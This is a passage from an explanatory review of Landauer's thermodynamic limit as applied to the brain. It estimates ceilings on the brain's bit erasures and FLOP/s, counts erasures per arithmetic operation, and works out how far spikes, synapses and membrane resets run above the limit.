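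Ma and Guo assume 86 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each. Dividing the ceiling equally among them gives about 80 billion erasures per second for each neuron and 16 million for each synapse. Carlsmith's wider range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives 7 million to 70 million per synapse. Sandberg's figures are 160 billion per neuron and 20 million per synapse, both affected by the error in the limit.

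These allowances are far larger than the signals that neuroscientists record. On Carlsmith's assumptions, a synapse receives a spike at most about once a second on average, so it could erase about 16 million bits for every spike that arrives. Even in the millisecond or so that a spike lasts, it could erase 16,000 bits. Carlsmith tentatively estimates that each synapse stores more than 5 bits. A synapse that stored 5 bits could erase all of them 3 million times a second within its allowance.

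The ceiling is not, however, far above what detailed simulations need. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard description of how ions cross a neuron's membrane, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s for each section of membrane, by the estimate Sandberg uses. Sandberg treated every synapse as one such section and found that the ceiling allowed only 16.6 erasures per FLOP. With the correct value of the limit, it allows about 7. A computer that erased more than about 7 bits per FLOP therefore could not run this simulation of the whole brain on 20 watts at body temperature.

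Sandberg took the comparison as a sign that synapses are fairly efficient computers. That follows only if reproducing a synapse's contribution to thought takes as much computing as the simulation uses. Sandberg also mentions a simpler neuron model that needs 13 FLOPs, compared with 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and the simpler model may reproduce the behaviour that matters.

### What a brain in a steady state erases

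The division treats the brain as if it only erased bits. In general, the minimum heat a system must release depends on how much its entropy falls between two moments. A brain's entropy is about the same as it was a second earlier, so the minimum heat for that second is close to zero. Applied to the whole brain in this way, the principle sets no upper limit on its computation.

Wolpert raised this problem when Carlsmith asked about the calculation. The brain is an open system that constantly takes in energy and new information. It is close to a non-equilibrium steady state, in which energy keeps flowing through the system while its overall statistics stay much the same. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2023) gives a parallel example from electronics. If a clocked circuit runs repeatedly on fresh random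 inputs, its entropy is the same at the same point in every cycle. The Landauer bound for a complete cycle is then zero, even though an ordinary circuit overwrites old data each time.

Recovering a useful bound requires considering the cycle's steps separately. Wolpert suggested a toy model in which the brain does one computation after another. New input raises the brain's entropy, the computation lowers it again, and Landauer's limit applies to each decrease.

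Suppose a machine stores 1,000 random bits in memory, uses them to compute an answer, and then clears the memory without consulting any other record of the input. Each clearing releases at least 1,000 times the Landauer limit, or 3.0 × 10^-18 joules, as heat. Twenty watts can therefore supply at most 6.7 × 10^18 rounds per second, which erase the same 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second. The memory has the same entropy at the start of every round, so comparing it only at those moments would miss all of this heat.

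The model leaves out the work that a machine could in principle capture each time the memory fills up again. To capture it, a brain would have to collect usable energy whenever new input or noise scrambled one of its bits. This seems very unlikely, since signals enter neurons through channels that let ions flow down their gradients, which uses up stored energy.

Wolpert's second complication is that the brain's bits are correlated, sometimes over long distances. A device that clears two identical copies of a random bit together needs to release only 0.69 kT of heat, while two devices that clear the copies separately release at least 1.39 kT in total. Wolpert and colleagues use correlated bits to show that two erasures can each be perfectly efficient on their own and still waste energy as a pair.

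Even when bits are correlated, the ceiling of 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second still holds as a limit on lost uncertainty, and a brain that cleared correlated bits separately would fall short of it. It can fail as a limit on how many memory cells the brain can reset, because a device that exploited perfect correlations between pairs of cells could reset twice as many. Nearby synapses might share information in this way, but it is harder to see how distant ones could, since the clearing process would need access to both.

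Third, Landauer's original formula assumes one heat bath, but the brain exchanges energy with several. The general version divides the heat flowing into each bath by that bath's temperature. The sum of these terms must be at least as large as the fall in entropy. If every bath is within a degree of 310 kelvin, using a single temperature introduces an error of less than half a percent. A rigorous calculation would also have to include chemical reservoirs, such as the supply of ATP, which the general theory covers but the simple division leaves out.

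In their 2023 paper, Wolpert and colleagues call Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers. Real machines have to finish in a limited time and repeat the same physical process every clock cycle, and these constraints produce heat beyond the minimum. This makes the bound a poor predictor of energy use, but it matters less when the bound is used as an upper limit on computation, because any additional heat leaves less of the 20 watts for erasing bits.

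Wolpert told Carlsmith that a rigorous version of the calculation would require a large research project, and that the simple version might appear in a popular science journal but not in a physics one. He still accepted it as a legitimate first-pass upper bound on the brain's erasures, though he expected it to overestimate the amount of computation substantially. He also thought that anyone who believes replicating the brain's computation takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s needs to respond to this calculation. Riedel was more confident and found the argument for a ceiling of about 10^22 erasures per second very convincing. Carlsmith adopted the figure but said he was still confused about some aspects of applying the limit to a brain.

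## How many bit erasures a floating-point operation takes

Dividing the ceiling of 6.7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second by the number of bits each operation erases gives a limit on arithmetic. Carlsmith puts this limit at about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each FLOP erases one bit. It falls to about 10^21 FLOP/s for operations on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10^19 FLOP/s assuming current digital multipliers.

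The answers differ because Landauer's principle can be applied to systems of different sizes. When it is applied to a whole addition, only the inputs and the result matter. Applying it to each logic gate also counts every intermediate value inside the adder, including values that a better-designed machine could have cleared without releasing heat.

### Two numbers in, one number out

Adding 58 and 23 gives 81. Someone who sees only the 81 cannot tell which numbers produced it, because 82 pairs of whole numbers, from 0 + 81 to 81 + 0, have the same sum. If all these pairs were equally likely, the addition lost log2 82, or about 6.4, bits of information.

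The number of bits an addition loses depends on the sum. Among 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255, only one pair adds up to 0, so that sum loses no information. But 256 pairs add up to 255, so that sum loses 8 bits. Hänninen, Lent and Snider (2014), in *Quantifying Irreversible Information Loss in Digital Circuits*, averaged the loss over every possible pair and got 7.3 bits. The loss for an operation on n-bit numbers is usually approximated as n bits, since two numbers go in and one comes out.

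This assumes that the machine discards both inputs. If it keeps the 23, it can recover the 58 by subtraction, so the addition is logically reversible and has no minimum heat. Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, built a system for costing whole programs on this distinction. They measure cost in erased bits and write w for the length of a word, the block of bits that a processor handles at once. In their system:

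- Replacing one of two numbers with their sum costs nothing.
- Replacing one number with the sum and the other with 0 costs w bits.
- Writing the sum in a third location costs nothing if that location is empty, and w bits if it holds old data.
- Deleting a word costs w bits, so a program that later throws the sum away pays w more.

It is easy to count the erasure of a result too often. Suppose a machine adds up 1,000 8-bit numbers, clearing each one as it goes, and keeps the running total to 8 bits. The 999 additions reduce 1,000 numbers to one, so they erase 8 bits each. Discarding the final total erases another 8 bits, which is negligible when spread over 999 additions. Counting 16 bits per addition, 8 for the addition and 8 for discarding its result, would count each intermediate total twice. The 16-bit figure is right only when nothing uses the result.

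Unlike a sum, the product of two n-bit numbers can be 2n bits long. A machine that keeps the whole product loses little information. For 4-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 15, the average loss is 1.9 bits, mainly because the product doesn't reveal the order of the factors and because anything times zero is zero. Of the 256 possible pairs, 31 give zero, and recording which of them occurred takes 5 bits. *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier* (Hänninen, Lu and colleagues, 2013) gives 5 erasures as the theoretical minimum for a 4-bit multiplication. Hardware often rounds the product back to n bits. Two random n-bit inputs contain 2n bits of information and the rounded result holds at most n, so the operation loses at least n bits.

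In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), the physicist Jared Kaplan estimates that computing systems in general use around one erasure per operation, reasoning that machines don't usually do a long series of complicated things with a bit before erasing it. One erasure is a good estimate for an operation on one or two bits, but too low for a FLOP in a conventional processor. This underestimate doesn't weaken Kaplan's argument, because Kaplan wanted to rule out large numbers of FLOPs per erasure.

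### Counting gate by gate

A processor adds two numbers by passing them through many logic gates, each of which handles a few bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If its inputs are random and it discards them, it loses 1.19 bits on average, as does an OR gate. Demaine and colleagues count 1 bit instead, because they compare the number of possible inputs, four, with the number of possible outputs, two, and ignore how often each occurs. Another part of the chip may still hold a copy of the inputs, but an ordinary gate can't use that copy to avoid releasing heat.

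Hänninen and colleagues calculated this effect for 8-bit addition by modelling a ripple-carry adder, which starts with the rightmost column and carries to the left, like addition on paper. The table gives the average loss when the boundary encloses larger or smaller parts of the adder.

| Smallest part treated as a unit | Average bits lost per 8-bit addition |
|---|---|
| The whole addition | 7.3 |
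| One column | 8.8 |
| XOR, AND and OR gates | 38 |
| Majority gates | 48 |
| NAND gates | 112 |

The rightmost column adds two digits and loses 0.5 bits. Each of the other seven adds two digits and a carry and loses 1.19 bits, for a total of 8.8 bits. Building one of these seven columns from five separate gates raises its loss to about 5.2 bits without changing its output. A majority gate, which outputs whichever value at least two of its three inputs share, loses 2 bits, and the adder needs 24 of these gates. NAND gates, which output the opposite of AND, are the usual building block in conventional chips. Each loses no more than an AND gate, but the adder needs many more of them.

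A simple design for multiplication, the array multiplier, multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other and adds the n² one-digit products with roughly n² one-column adders. If it is built entirely from majority gates, each product takes one gate and each column adder takes three. Each gate erases 2 bits, so the multiplier erases about 8n² bits in total, which is 512 for 8-bit numbers and 8,192 for 32-bit numbers. Carlsmith's figure of 10^19 FLOP/s corresponds to about 512 erasures per operation. Doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the loss in the gates, although the loss between inputs and output only doubles.

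Erasure counts for real designs vary around this formula. The 4-bit multiplier that Hänninen, Lu and colleagues laid out on silicon has about 140 NAND and NOR gates. They allowed for up to 2 bits erased per gate, or up to 280 in total, while the formula gives 128. At the average of 1.19 bits per gate, the same circuit would erase 166. All three counts are far above the theoretical minimum of 5.

*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) counts one erasure per gate and lists the gate counts of five multiplier designs. An 8-bit multiplier takes between 33 and 384 gates, and a 32-bit one takes between 1,077 and 6,144. The paper uses 1,000 as a round figure for 32-bit numbers, which puts the minimum energy of a multiplication at about 3 × 10^-18 joules. The formula 8n² gives eight times as many erasures, so the count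 is uncertain by nearly a factor of ten even at the level of gates.

The loss also depends on the order in which the gates operate, not just on their number. The 4-bit multiplier's gates lose up to 280 bits in ordinary use, but none when it runs in a reversible mode. In this mode, each stage holds its values steady while the later stages work. Once the multiplier has its answer, the stages unwind in reverse order, which clears the intermediate values without erasing them. One multiplication then takes 11 steps forward and 11 back.

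### Counting transistors

Gates consist of transistors, the electrical switches on a chip. Commonly quoted figures are about 3,000 transistors for an 8-bit multiplier and over 20,000 for a 32-bit one. The designs that Hamerly and colleagues list use 168 to 1,920 transistors for 8 bits and 5,208 to 30,720 for 32 bits. If every transistor switched once per multiplication and erased one bit each time, a multiplication would erase as many bits as the multiplier has transistors.

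This probably overstates the loss of information. A gate in those designs uses about five transistors together to set only one output bit. Hamerly and colleagues therefore base their limit on gates, which stay the same whatever physical parts they are made of.

A whole chip also contains transistors that fetch instructions, move data and keep time. By Carlsmith's figures, Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second, but it performs only 10^14 FLOP/s. That is 200,000 transistor-ticks per FLOP. Carlsmith argued that counting a machine's smallest parts can greatly exaggerate how much it computes, and so can counting erasures. Even if every transistor erased a bit at every tick, the minimum heat would be only about 0.02 percent of the energy the chip uses.

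Demaine and colleagues give two extremes for how many bits an Intel server processor erases in a 64-bit computation. The low extreme is 64 bits, just enough to overwrite one register, a small store inside the processor. The high extreme is 4.3 billion bits, one for each transistor. They say only that the true number is probably in between.

### The ceiling in operations per second

Dividing 6.7 × 10^21 by each of these counts gives the number of operations per second that 20 watts could support at body temperature.

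| How the erasures are counted | Erasures per operation | Ceiling (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| One per operation | 1 | 6.7 × 10^21 |
| Inputs against output, 8-bit | 8 | 8.4 × 10^20 |
| Inputs against output, 32-bit | 32 | 2.1 × 10^20 |
| Inputs against output, 64-bit | 64 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| NAND gates, 8-bit addition | 112 | 6.0 × 10^19 |
| Gates, 8-bit multiplication (8n²) | 512 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
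| Transistors, 8-bit multiplication | 3,000 | 2.2 × 10^18 |
| Gates, 32-bit multiplication (8n²) | 8,192 | 8.2 × 10^17 |
| Transistors, 32-bit multiplication | 20,000 | 3.4 × 10^17 |
| All transistors on a V100, every tick | 200,000 | 3.4 × 10^16 |

The table has no row for an addition that keeps one of its inputs. Such an addition erases nothing, so Landauer's principle sets no limit on how many a machine can do. The choice of what to count affects the ceiling far more than the uncertainty in the brain's power does. Published figures for that power range from 10 to 25 watts, which changes the ceiling by a factor of only 2.5, and body temperature varies too little to matter.

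### Formats, running totals and uneven inputs

The counts so far are for whole numbers, and they differ somewhat for floating-point numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent and 23 for its significant digits, plus a leading 1 that the hardware doesn't store. To multiply two such numbers, a processor multiplies their 24-bit significant digits, adds their exponents and rounds the result. The formula for the gates gives 8 × 24², or 4,608 erasures, instead of the 8,192 for 32-bit whole numbers. Adding the exponents takes a few dozen more. For 64-bit numbers, which have 53 significant bits, the count falls from 32,768 to 22,472.

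Rounding can also make an addition irreversible even if the machine keeps one input. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. A machine that keeps the larger number and the sum cannot recover the 1. The amount of information lost this way depends on how much the two numbers differ in size.

Neural networks do most of their arithmetic in multiply-accumulate steps, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. People usually count each step as two FLOPs. The machine still has both factors afterwards, so in exact arithmetic it could recover the old total by subtracting their product. Hamerly and colleagues therefore call the step "technically a reversible operation". They still apply Landauer's limit to it because all realistic computers carry it out with irreversible gates, although an analogue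 device can avoid them.

The count per FLOP falls further if the boundary encloses a longer calculation. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiply-accumulate steps, or two billion FLOPs. If the entries are random 8-bit numbers, and the machine rounds the results to 8 bits and discards both input matrices, 16 million bits become at most 8 million. That is a loss of at least about 0.004 bits per FLOP. Performing every step with majority gates would erase at least 560 bits per step, or 280 per FLOP, which is about 70,000 times as many.

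A machine can approach the lower figure only if it clears its intermediate results reversibly, which can be done efficiently for some problems. Demaine and colleagues studied the use of a variant of matrix multiplication to find the shortest routes between all pairs of V points. The standard method erases a number of bits proportional to V³ log V. Their partly reversible version reduces this to V² log V, and its running time and memory grow no faster than the standard method's. It therefore erases fewer bits per operation as V increases.

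All of these counts also assume that every input is equally likely, which Hänninen and colleagues acknowledge is not quite right for many applications. An 8-bit number that is zero nine times out of ten, and otherwise random, carries only 1.3 bits of information. A machine designed around those odds could erase it with about a sixth of the usual heat, but an ordinary reset would release as much heat as before, as it does with a single biased bit. Zeros are common in neural networks, and Carlsmith cites an estimate from the chip maker Cerebras that hardware which doesn't skip them wastes 50 to 98 percent of its multiplications.

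The same thing happens inside circuits. In a one-column adder with a carry, the OR gate combines two partial carries that are never both 1. When the column's input digits are random, the gate loses 0.5 bits on average. Hänninen and colleagues' method gives 0.79 because it treats all four of the gate's possible inputs as equally likely. Known facts about the data can also reduce the number of bits a whole operation loses. Dividing a whole number by four and dropping the remainder normally loses 2 bits, but if the number is always even, it loses only 1.

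### The claim that the brain runs at 79 percent of the limit

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, the 2025 paper by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo, assumes 128 erasures per floating-point operation, two for every bit in a 64-bit number. At 6.24 × 10^18 FLOPs per second, this gives 2.37 watts, which the paper compares with a budget of 3 watts. The result depends heavily on the number of erasures assumed.

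| Erasures per FLOP | Minimum power (watts) | Compared with 3 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (inputs against output) | 1.19 | 40% |
| 128 (both inputs, nothing kept) | 2.37 | 79% |
| 22,472 (gates, 53 significant bits) | 416 | 139 times |
| 32,768 (gates, 64 bits) | 607 | 202 times |

One 64-bit result normally remains for later use, in which case the operation should be counted as 64 bit erasures and the efficiency drops by half. A brain that worked like a conventional digital multiplier would need 20 to 30 times its supply of 20 watts. Either the brain doesn't multiply that way or it performs far fewer operations than assumed in the paper, and quite possibly both.

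The number of operations comes from Ma and Guo's own model of the brain, in which groups of neurons store information as repeating patterns of spikes. They estimate that the whole brain can store up to 7.48 × 10^18 bytes. They then assume that it can operate on all of this memory once in each repetition of a pattern, and count one FLOP for every three numbers' worth of storage, two for the inputs and one for the output:

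FLOP/s = storage in bits ÷ (3 × bits per number × repetition time)

With 64-bit numbers, their figures imply a repetition time of about 50 milliseconds. Multiplying both sides by two erasures for every bit in a number gives the rate of erasure:

erasures per second = 2 × storage in bits ÷ (3 × repetition time)

The length of the numbers cancels out, so the FLOPs don't affect the final result. The 79 percent figure amounts to assuming that the brain erases the equivalent of two-thirds of its total storage 20 times a second. Nothing in the model requires this. Reading a stored pattern doesn't have to erase it, and a memory that lost so much so often would be of little use.

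The storage estimate is uncertain too. Ma and Guo also give a conservative figure of 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, about 900 times smaller. Using this figure with the same formula and repetition time gives a minimum of 2.6 milliwatts, or 0.09 percent of the 3 watts. A separate method, which converts each spike into a number of FLOPs, gives 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s and an efficiency of 22 percent.

The paper treats the fact that 2.37 watts is close to 3 watts as support for its model. But reasonable changes to the inputs give results ranging from less than a thousandth of the available power to 200 times that power, so a match at one setting is weak evidence. The paper also concedes that the architecture it describes is poorly suited to floating-point operations, and whether the brain does anything like a FLOP is a separate question.

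### Choosing a count

A cautious upper bound on FLOP/s should assume few erasures per operation, because fewer erasures give a higher ceiling. One erasure per FLOP gives a ceiling of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Counting n erasures lowers the ceiling, but this assumes that each operation erases one of its inputs. Neither ceiling is a strict physical limit on arithmetic, since a reversible machine could exceed both.

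Gate counts are useful for estimating how fast a conventional digital computer could run on 20 watts if every gate reached the Landauer limit. It could perform about 10^19 8-bit multiplications per second, or fewer than 10^18 32-bit multiplications. These lower figures are not tighter bounds on the brain, because they result from digital multipliers discarding many intermediate values, which neurons need not do. For the performance of an existing chip, measured joules per FLOP are more useful than any count of erasures.

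None of these counts can show how close the brain comes to the limit, because that requires comparing the brain's energy use with the information its neurons and synapses handle.

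## How far neurons and synapses run above the limit

A device's multiple of the limit compares the energy it spends with the least energy its erasures require:

multiple = energy spent ÷ (bits erased × kT ln 2)

A neuron's multiple of the limit is the energy it uses divided by the minimum energy needed to erase the same number of bits, so a perfect eraser has a multiple of 1. Physiologists can estimate the energy fairly well from the glucose a piece of brain consumes or the number of ions its pumps have to move. They have no comparable way to count the bits, because the count depends on which differences between a neuron's states matter to the brain, and deciding that requires a theory of what the neuron computes. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Wolpert told Carlsmith that we know too little about how the brain computes to state the question of its efficiency precisely.

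If a spike uses 10^-10 joules and carries one bit of information, it uses 34 billion times the energy Landauer's limit requires. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, estimated that a spike carries roughly 10 bits, which lowers the multiple to 3.4 billion. If molecules inside the cell also erased a billion useful bits during each spike, the multiple would be only 34.

Most published estimates also count the bits a signal carries, while Landauer's principle applies to the bits a device erases. The two counts can differ because moving a bit doesn't require releasing any minimum amount of heat. But a neuron reuses the same membrane and synapses, and each new signal replaces the last. Unless the cell keeps a usable record of the old signals, the number of bits it receives is a reasonable estimate of the number it eventually erases.

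### The energy of a spike

Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report estimates that a typical cortical spike uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT. At one bit per spike, that is 14 billion to 140 billion times Landauer's limit. A cruder calculation gives a figure in the same range. If 100 billion neurons share 20 watts and each fires once a second, a spike uses 2 × 10^-10 joules, or 4.7 × 10^10 kT. Wolpert told Carlsmith that all the complicated machinery of a spike serves to transmit a single bit, and that he expected it to be very far from the theoretical limits.

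In *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, Danko Georgiev and colleagues estimated how much ATP a pyramidal neuron uses per spike. Pyramidal neurons make up over 70 percent of cortical neurons. From the length and thickness of their branches, the team calculated that about 150 million sodium ions must enter to change the membrane's voltage during a spike. They multiplied this by four because potassium leaves while sodium is still entering, so the two currents partly cancel. Each ATP molecule expels three sodium ions, so restoring the balance takes about 200 million ATP molecules. Releasing chemicals at the cell's output synapses takes another 44 million, and handling the incoming signals that set off the spike takes 119 million.

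The total is 363 million ATP molecules, or 23.28 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules), which is 7.8 billion times the Landauer limit. Adding the energy that keeps the neuron and its supporting cells ready between spikes brings the total to 28.15 picojoules.

This is below Carlsmith's range mainly because of the firing rate. Georgiev and colleagues assumed that the cortex uses all its spare energy for spikes, which allows an average of 9.6 spikes per second. They cite recordings of spontaneous activity that averaged 3.28 per second in rats and 1.88 in mice. The human cortex uses about 271 picowatts per neuron, so if its neurons fired once a second, each spike would account for 271 picojoules, or 91 billion times the limit. The anatomy adds some uncertainty too, because only 6 of the 749 neurons in the data set were human and the axon lengths came from mice.

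The energy assumed per ATP molecule makes less difference. Georgiev and colleagues use 0.4 electronvolts, or 15 kT, while Carlsmith uses 25 kT. With Carlsmith's value, their estimate for a spike would be 39 picojoules instead of 23.

Georgiev and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cortex computes at the Landauer limit. Sodium channels contain voltage sensors, charged parts of the protein that shift when the voltage across the membrane changes. They propose that a proton hops between neighbouring charged sites on a sensor, and they count each hop as one elementary logical operation. They count a metal ion's passage through an open channel as six more operations, because moving one charge through 110 millivolts takes 5.94 times the Landauer energy.

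But this only restates the energy in units of kT ln 2, without showing that a bit is erased each time an ion crosses. Sodium ions are interchangeable, and the membrane's voltage depends on how many have crossed, not on which ones. This scheme would count the 600 million ions that enter during a spike as 3.6 billion operations, yet 30 bits are enough to record any total from zero to 600 million. Voltage differences between parts of the cell raise the number of bits somewhat, but nowhere near 3.6 billion.

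### What a bit costs at a synapse

A single synaptic event uses far less energy than a spike, since one spike reaches thousands of synapses. Sandberg quotes the physicist Karlheinz Meier's calculation of 10^-14 joules per transmission, or 3.4 million times the limit. Georgiev and colleagues use figures that also add up to about 10^-14 joules. When a synapse releases one packet of its chemical messenger, the receiving cell needs about 137,000 ATP molecules to pump out the ions that enter, and recycling the packet takes another 23,400.

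The multiple of 3.4 million is based on an assumption of one bit per event. In 1998 Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson avoided that assumption by estimating both energy and information in cells of the blowfly's retina, which signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. Carlsmith summarises the results as 10^5 to 10^8 kT per bit for synapses and cells, but admits having no clear sense of what it means here for a cell to "observe" a bit.

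Later accounts of this experiment don't quite agree on the energy used per bit. *Brain activity and cognition*, a 2015 review by Collell and Fauquet, gives about 5 × 10^-14 joules, "or equivalently" 10^4 ATP molecules, but that many molecules supply only about 10^-15 joules, roughly a fiftieth as much. The smaller figure, about 250,000 kT, fits a single synapse, since Karbowski's *Information thermodynamics* (2024) gives about 10^5 kT for sending one bit through a chemical synapse. The larger figure, about 12 million kT, is more plausible for a whole cell. Collell and Fauquet also warn that the energy per bit will vary greatly with the type of neuron, the brain region and the task.

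The energy used per bit varies even within one cell. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded from light-sensitive cells in four species of fly. The cells sent more information in brighter light and used more energy to do so. But about 20 percent of their maximum consumption went on maintaining their voltage in the dark, and they used this energy at every light level, so the energy per bit fell as the information rate rose. If the rest of the energy were proportional to the information, a cell working at a twentieth of its top rate would use 24 percent of its maximum power, and almost five times as much energy per bit as at its top rate.

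Storing a bit takes more energy than sending one. Karbowski estimates that a synapse uses about 5 × 10^6 kT for each bit it acquires during learning, which is 7 million times the limit. Storage adds little to the brain's total energy use because learning is slow. At low firing rates, the chemistry behind learning uses 4 to 11 percent as much energy as synaptic transmission.

### Resetting a neuron's membrane

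In *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) found it puzzling that neurons would waste all but a ten-millionth of their energy after natural selection had had 600 million years to make them efficient. They started with a simple neuron that adds up its inputs as electric charge on its membrane, fires when the voltage reaches a threshold, and then returns to rest. They argued that Landauer's limit applies to the return to rest because it clears the accumulated sum.

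In their example the voltage inside the cell rises from −66 millivolts to −50, and the reset brings it back. They treat the membrane as a capacitor of 300 picofarads. The energy needed to restore its charge is:

½ × (3 × 10^-10) × (0.066² − 0.050²) = 2.8 × 10^-13 joules

The membrane is already charged, so to change its voltage by 16 millivolts, the cell has to move the extra charge against an average of 58 millivolts. Using only the square of the 16-millivolt change in the calculation would give an energy about seven times too small.

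Levy and colleagues assume that a neuron conveys information through the time between spikes, which averages 125 milliseconds at 8 spikes per second. They also assume that the brain can time each interval to about an eighth of a millisecond and that each interval carries 6 bits, enough to pick out one of 64 alternatives. The reset then uses 4.6 × 10^-14 joules per bit. They put this at 17 million times Landauer's limit, but their inputs give a figure closer to 16 million.

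Real neurons also receive inhibitory signals, which counteract excitatory signals. Levy and colleagues estimate that a neuron at rest, with no inhibition, would need only 25 synaptic events to reach its threshold. They expect about 2,500 successful events between spikes in a working cortex, so inhibition and leakage cancel 99 percent of the excitation. This raises the energy use a hundredfold, to about 1.6 billion times the limit.

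The extra inputs may still be useful, because a neuron that averages many noisy signals can estimate their strength more accurately. However, the information grows only as half the base-2 logarithm of the number of inputs. It takes 4,096 inputs to get 6 bits, and four times as many to get a seventh. Energy use rises in proportion to the number of inputs, so each additional bit takes more energy than the one before.

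### A single step near kT ln 2

Levy and colleagues argued that most of this energy goes to communication within the cell. A neuron receives inputs all over its branches, called dendrites, but firing is triggered at the initial segment, a short stretch at the start of the axon. To influence firing, a synapse has to change the voltage of a large area of membrane in between. On this view, the only computation is done by sodium channels at the initial segment, which respond to the voltage and, in effect, add up to a threshold.

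That response takes little energy. The initial segment has about 750 of the relevant channels, and at threshold half of their sensors' charge has moved. That charge is 3.1 × 10^-16 coulombs, and moving it through 52 millivolts takes 1.6 × 10^-17 joules. The team attributed 99.998 percent of the synaptic energy to communication by comparing the sensors' electrical capacity with that of the whole membrane. Even so, the sensors' energy divided by 6 bits is about 900 times Landauer's limit per bit.

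For an estimate closer to the limit, the paper considers the last sensor to move before the neuron fires. This movement carries 2.6 elementary charges through 50 millivolts, which takes 2.1 × 10^-20 joules, or 4.9 kT. The paper converts this to 5.6 times kT ln 2 and matches it with the 6 bits in the interval between spikes. But dividing 4.9 by ln 2 (0.693) gives 7.0, so the step uses 1.2 times the limit per bit, rather than slightly less than the limit as the published figure implies.

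The result depends more on crediting all 6 bits to the last sensor than on the arithmetic. The other sensors had to move first, and the dendrites had to raise the voltage until one more movement could make the neuron fire. Levy and colleagues defend their choice by conjecturing that the last five or so synaptic events set the neuron's firing time precisely enough to supply the 6 bits. This would require something in the cell to sharpen signals that the dendrites have blurred. They suggest that ordinary voltage-sensitive channels do this, but they describe the required timing precision as a guess and offer no experiment to test it.

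They also compare synaptic signals with thermal noise, the random jitter in voltage that heat causes. On a 300-picofarad membrane, this jitter is about 3.8 microvolts. Dividing the 16-millivolt rise by 5,000 inputs gives 3.2 microvolts each, which the team took as evidence that synapses work close to the thermal limit. But 3.2 microvolts is the average net effect of an input after inhibition has cancelled nearly all the excitation. They also estimate that 25 uninhibited events can fire a resting cell, which means a single event raises the voltage by 640 microvolts, about 170 times the thermal noise. Karbowski adds that heat is not the main source of noise in a whole neuron.

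The team anticipates the obvious objection that an efficient last step hardly matters if 99.998 percent of the energy goes elsewhere. They suggest that the first neurons had few synapses and short dendrites, so computation accounted for a substantial part of their energy use. Evolution could have made computation efficient then and kept the mechanism as dendrites grew. That might explain why a sensor is efficient, but it doesn't reduce the energy a modern neuron uses.

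*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, a later paper by Levy and Victoria Calvert, assigns 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. Even without long-distance communication, they found that neural computation falls short of the ideal by a factor of 10^8. Excluding communication therefore brings a neuron near the limit only if signals inside the cell also count as communication. Some of this energy use may be unavoidable in any working computer. The writer Jacob Cannell, whose claims are the subject of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, argues that the brain is close to the practical limits.

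### Information lost to chaos

Sandberg's estimate that the brain loses about one bit per neuron per spike comes from the mathematics of chaotic systems. In such a system, two states that start almost alike drift apart exponentially, at a rate called a Lyapunov exponent. If the exponent is 0.693 per second, the gap doubles every second. Each time it doubles, an observer who knew the starting state to a fixed precision loses one bit of knowledge about the current state.

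A network of neurons has many such exponents, one for each independent direction in which its state can change. Some are positive and others are negative, and states draw together in the directions with negative exponents. The sum of the positive exponents is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, the overall rate of information loss. Monteforte and Wolf calculated this entropy for networks of theta neurons, a simplified model that describes each cell by a single angle, and found roughly one bit over a wide range of settings.

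If each neuron spikes once per second, the whole brain loses 10^11 bits per second, which would take only 3.0 × 10^-10 watts at the Landauer limit. (Sandberg's own figure is lower because of the error in the limit.) The brain uses 20 watts, which is 67 billion times that minimum, or nearly 11 orders of magnitude more.

The dynamical calculation mostly repeats the estimates based on spikes, so it gives them little independent support. Dividing 20 watts by 10^11 bits per second gives 2 × 10^-10 joules per bit, the same figure as dividing it by 10^11 spikes per second. The calculation does add a reason to credit a spike with about one bit, rather than a thousand or a million.

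This reason is limited because positive Lyapunov exponents describe how fast uncertainty grows, whereas Landauer's principle concerns different states becoming the same, which is closer to what negative exponents describe. In a system that dissipates energy, the negative exponents outweigh the positive ones, so counting them would give a larger information loss and a smaller multiple of the limit.

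### Entropy production in brain recordings

Several recent studies estimate the brain's entropy production from recordings of its activity. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) describes the method. Researchers record a signal and compare its statistics with those of the same signal played backwards. In a system at thermal equilibrium, the two are indistinguishable. If activity passes from region A to B to C much more often than from C to B to A, the system is out of equilibrium and must be producing entropy. The average entropy produced is at least:

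k × average of ln (probability of the sequence ÷ probability of the reversed sequence)

The review reports that this irreversibility is higher when people perform a task than when they rest. *Entropy production and irreversibility in the linearized stochastic Amari neural model* (2025) cites studies in which irreversibility also varies with level of consciousness, and others that link it to the brain's hierarchical wiring.

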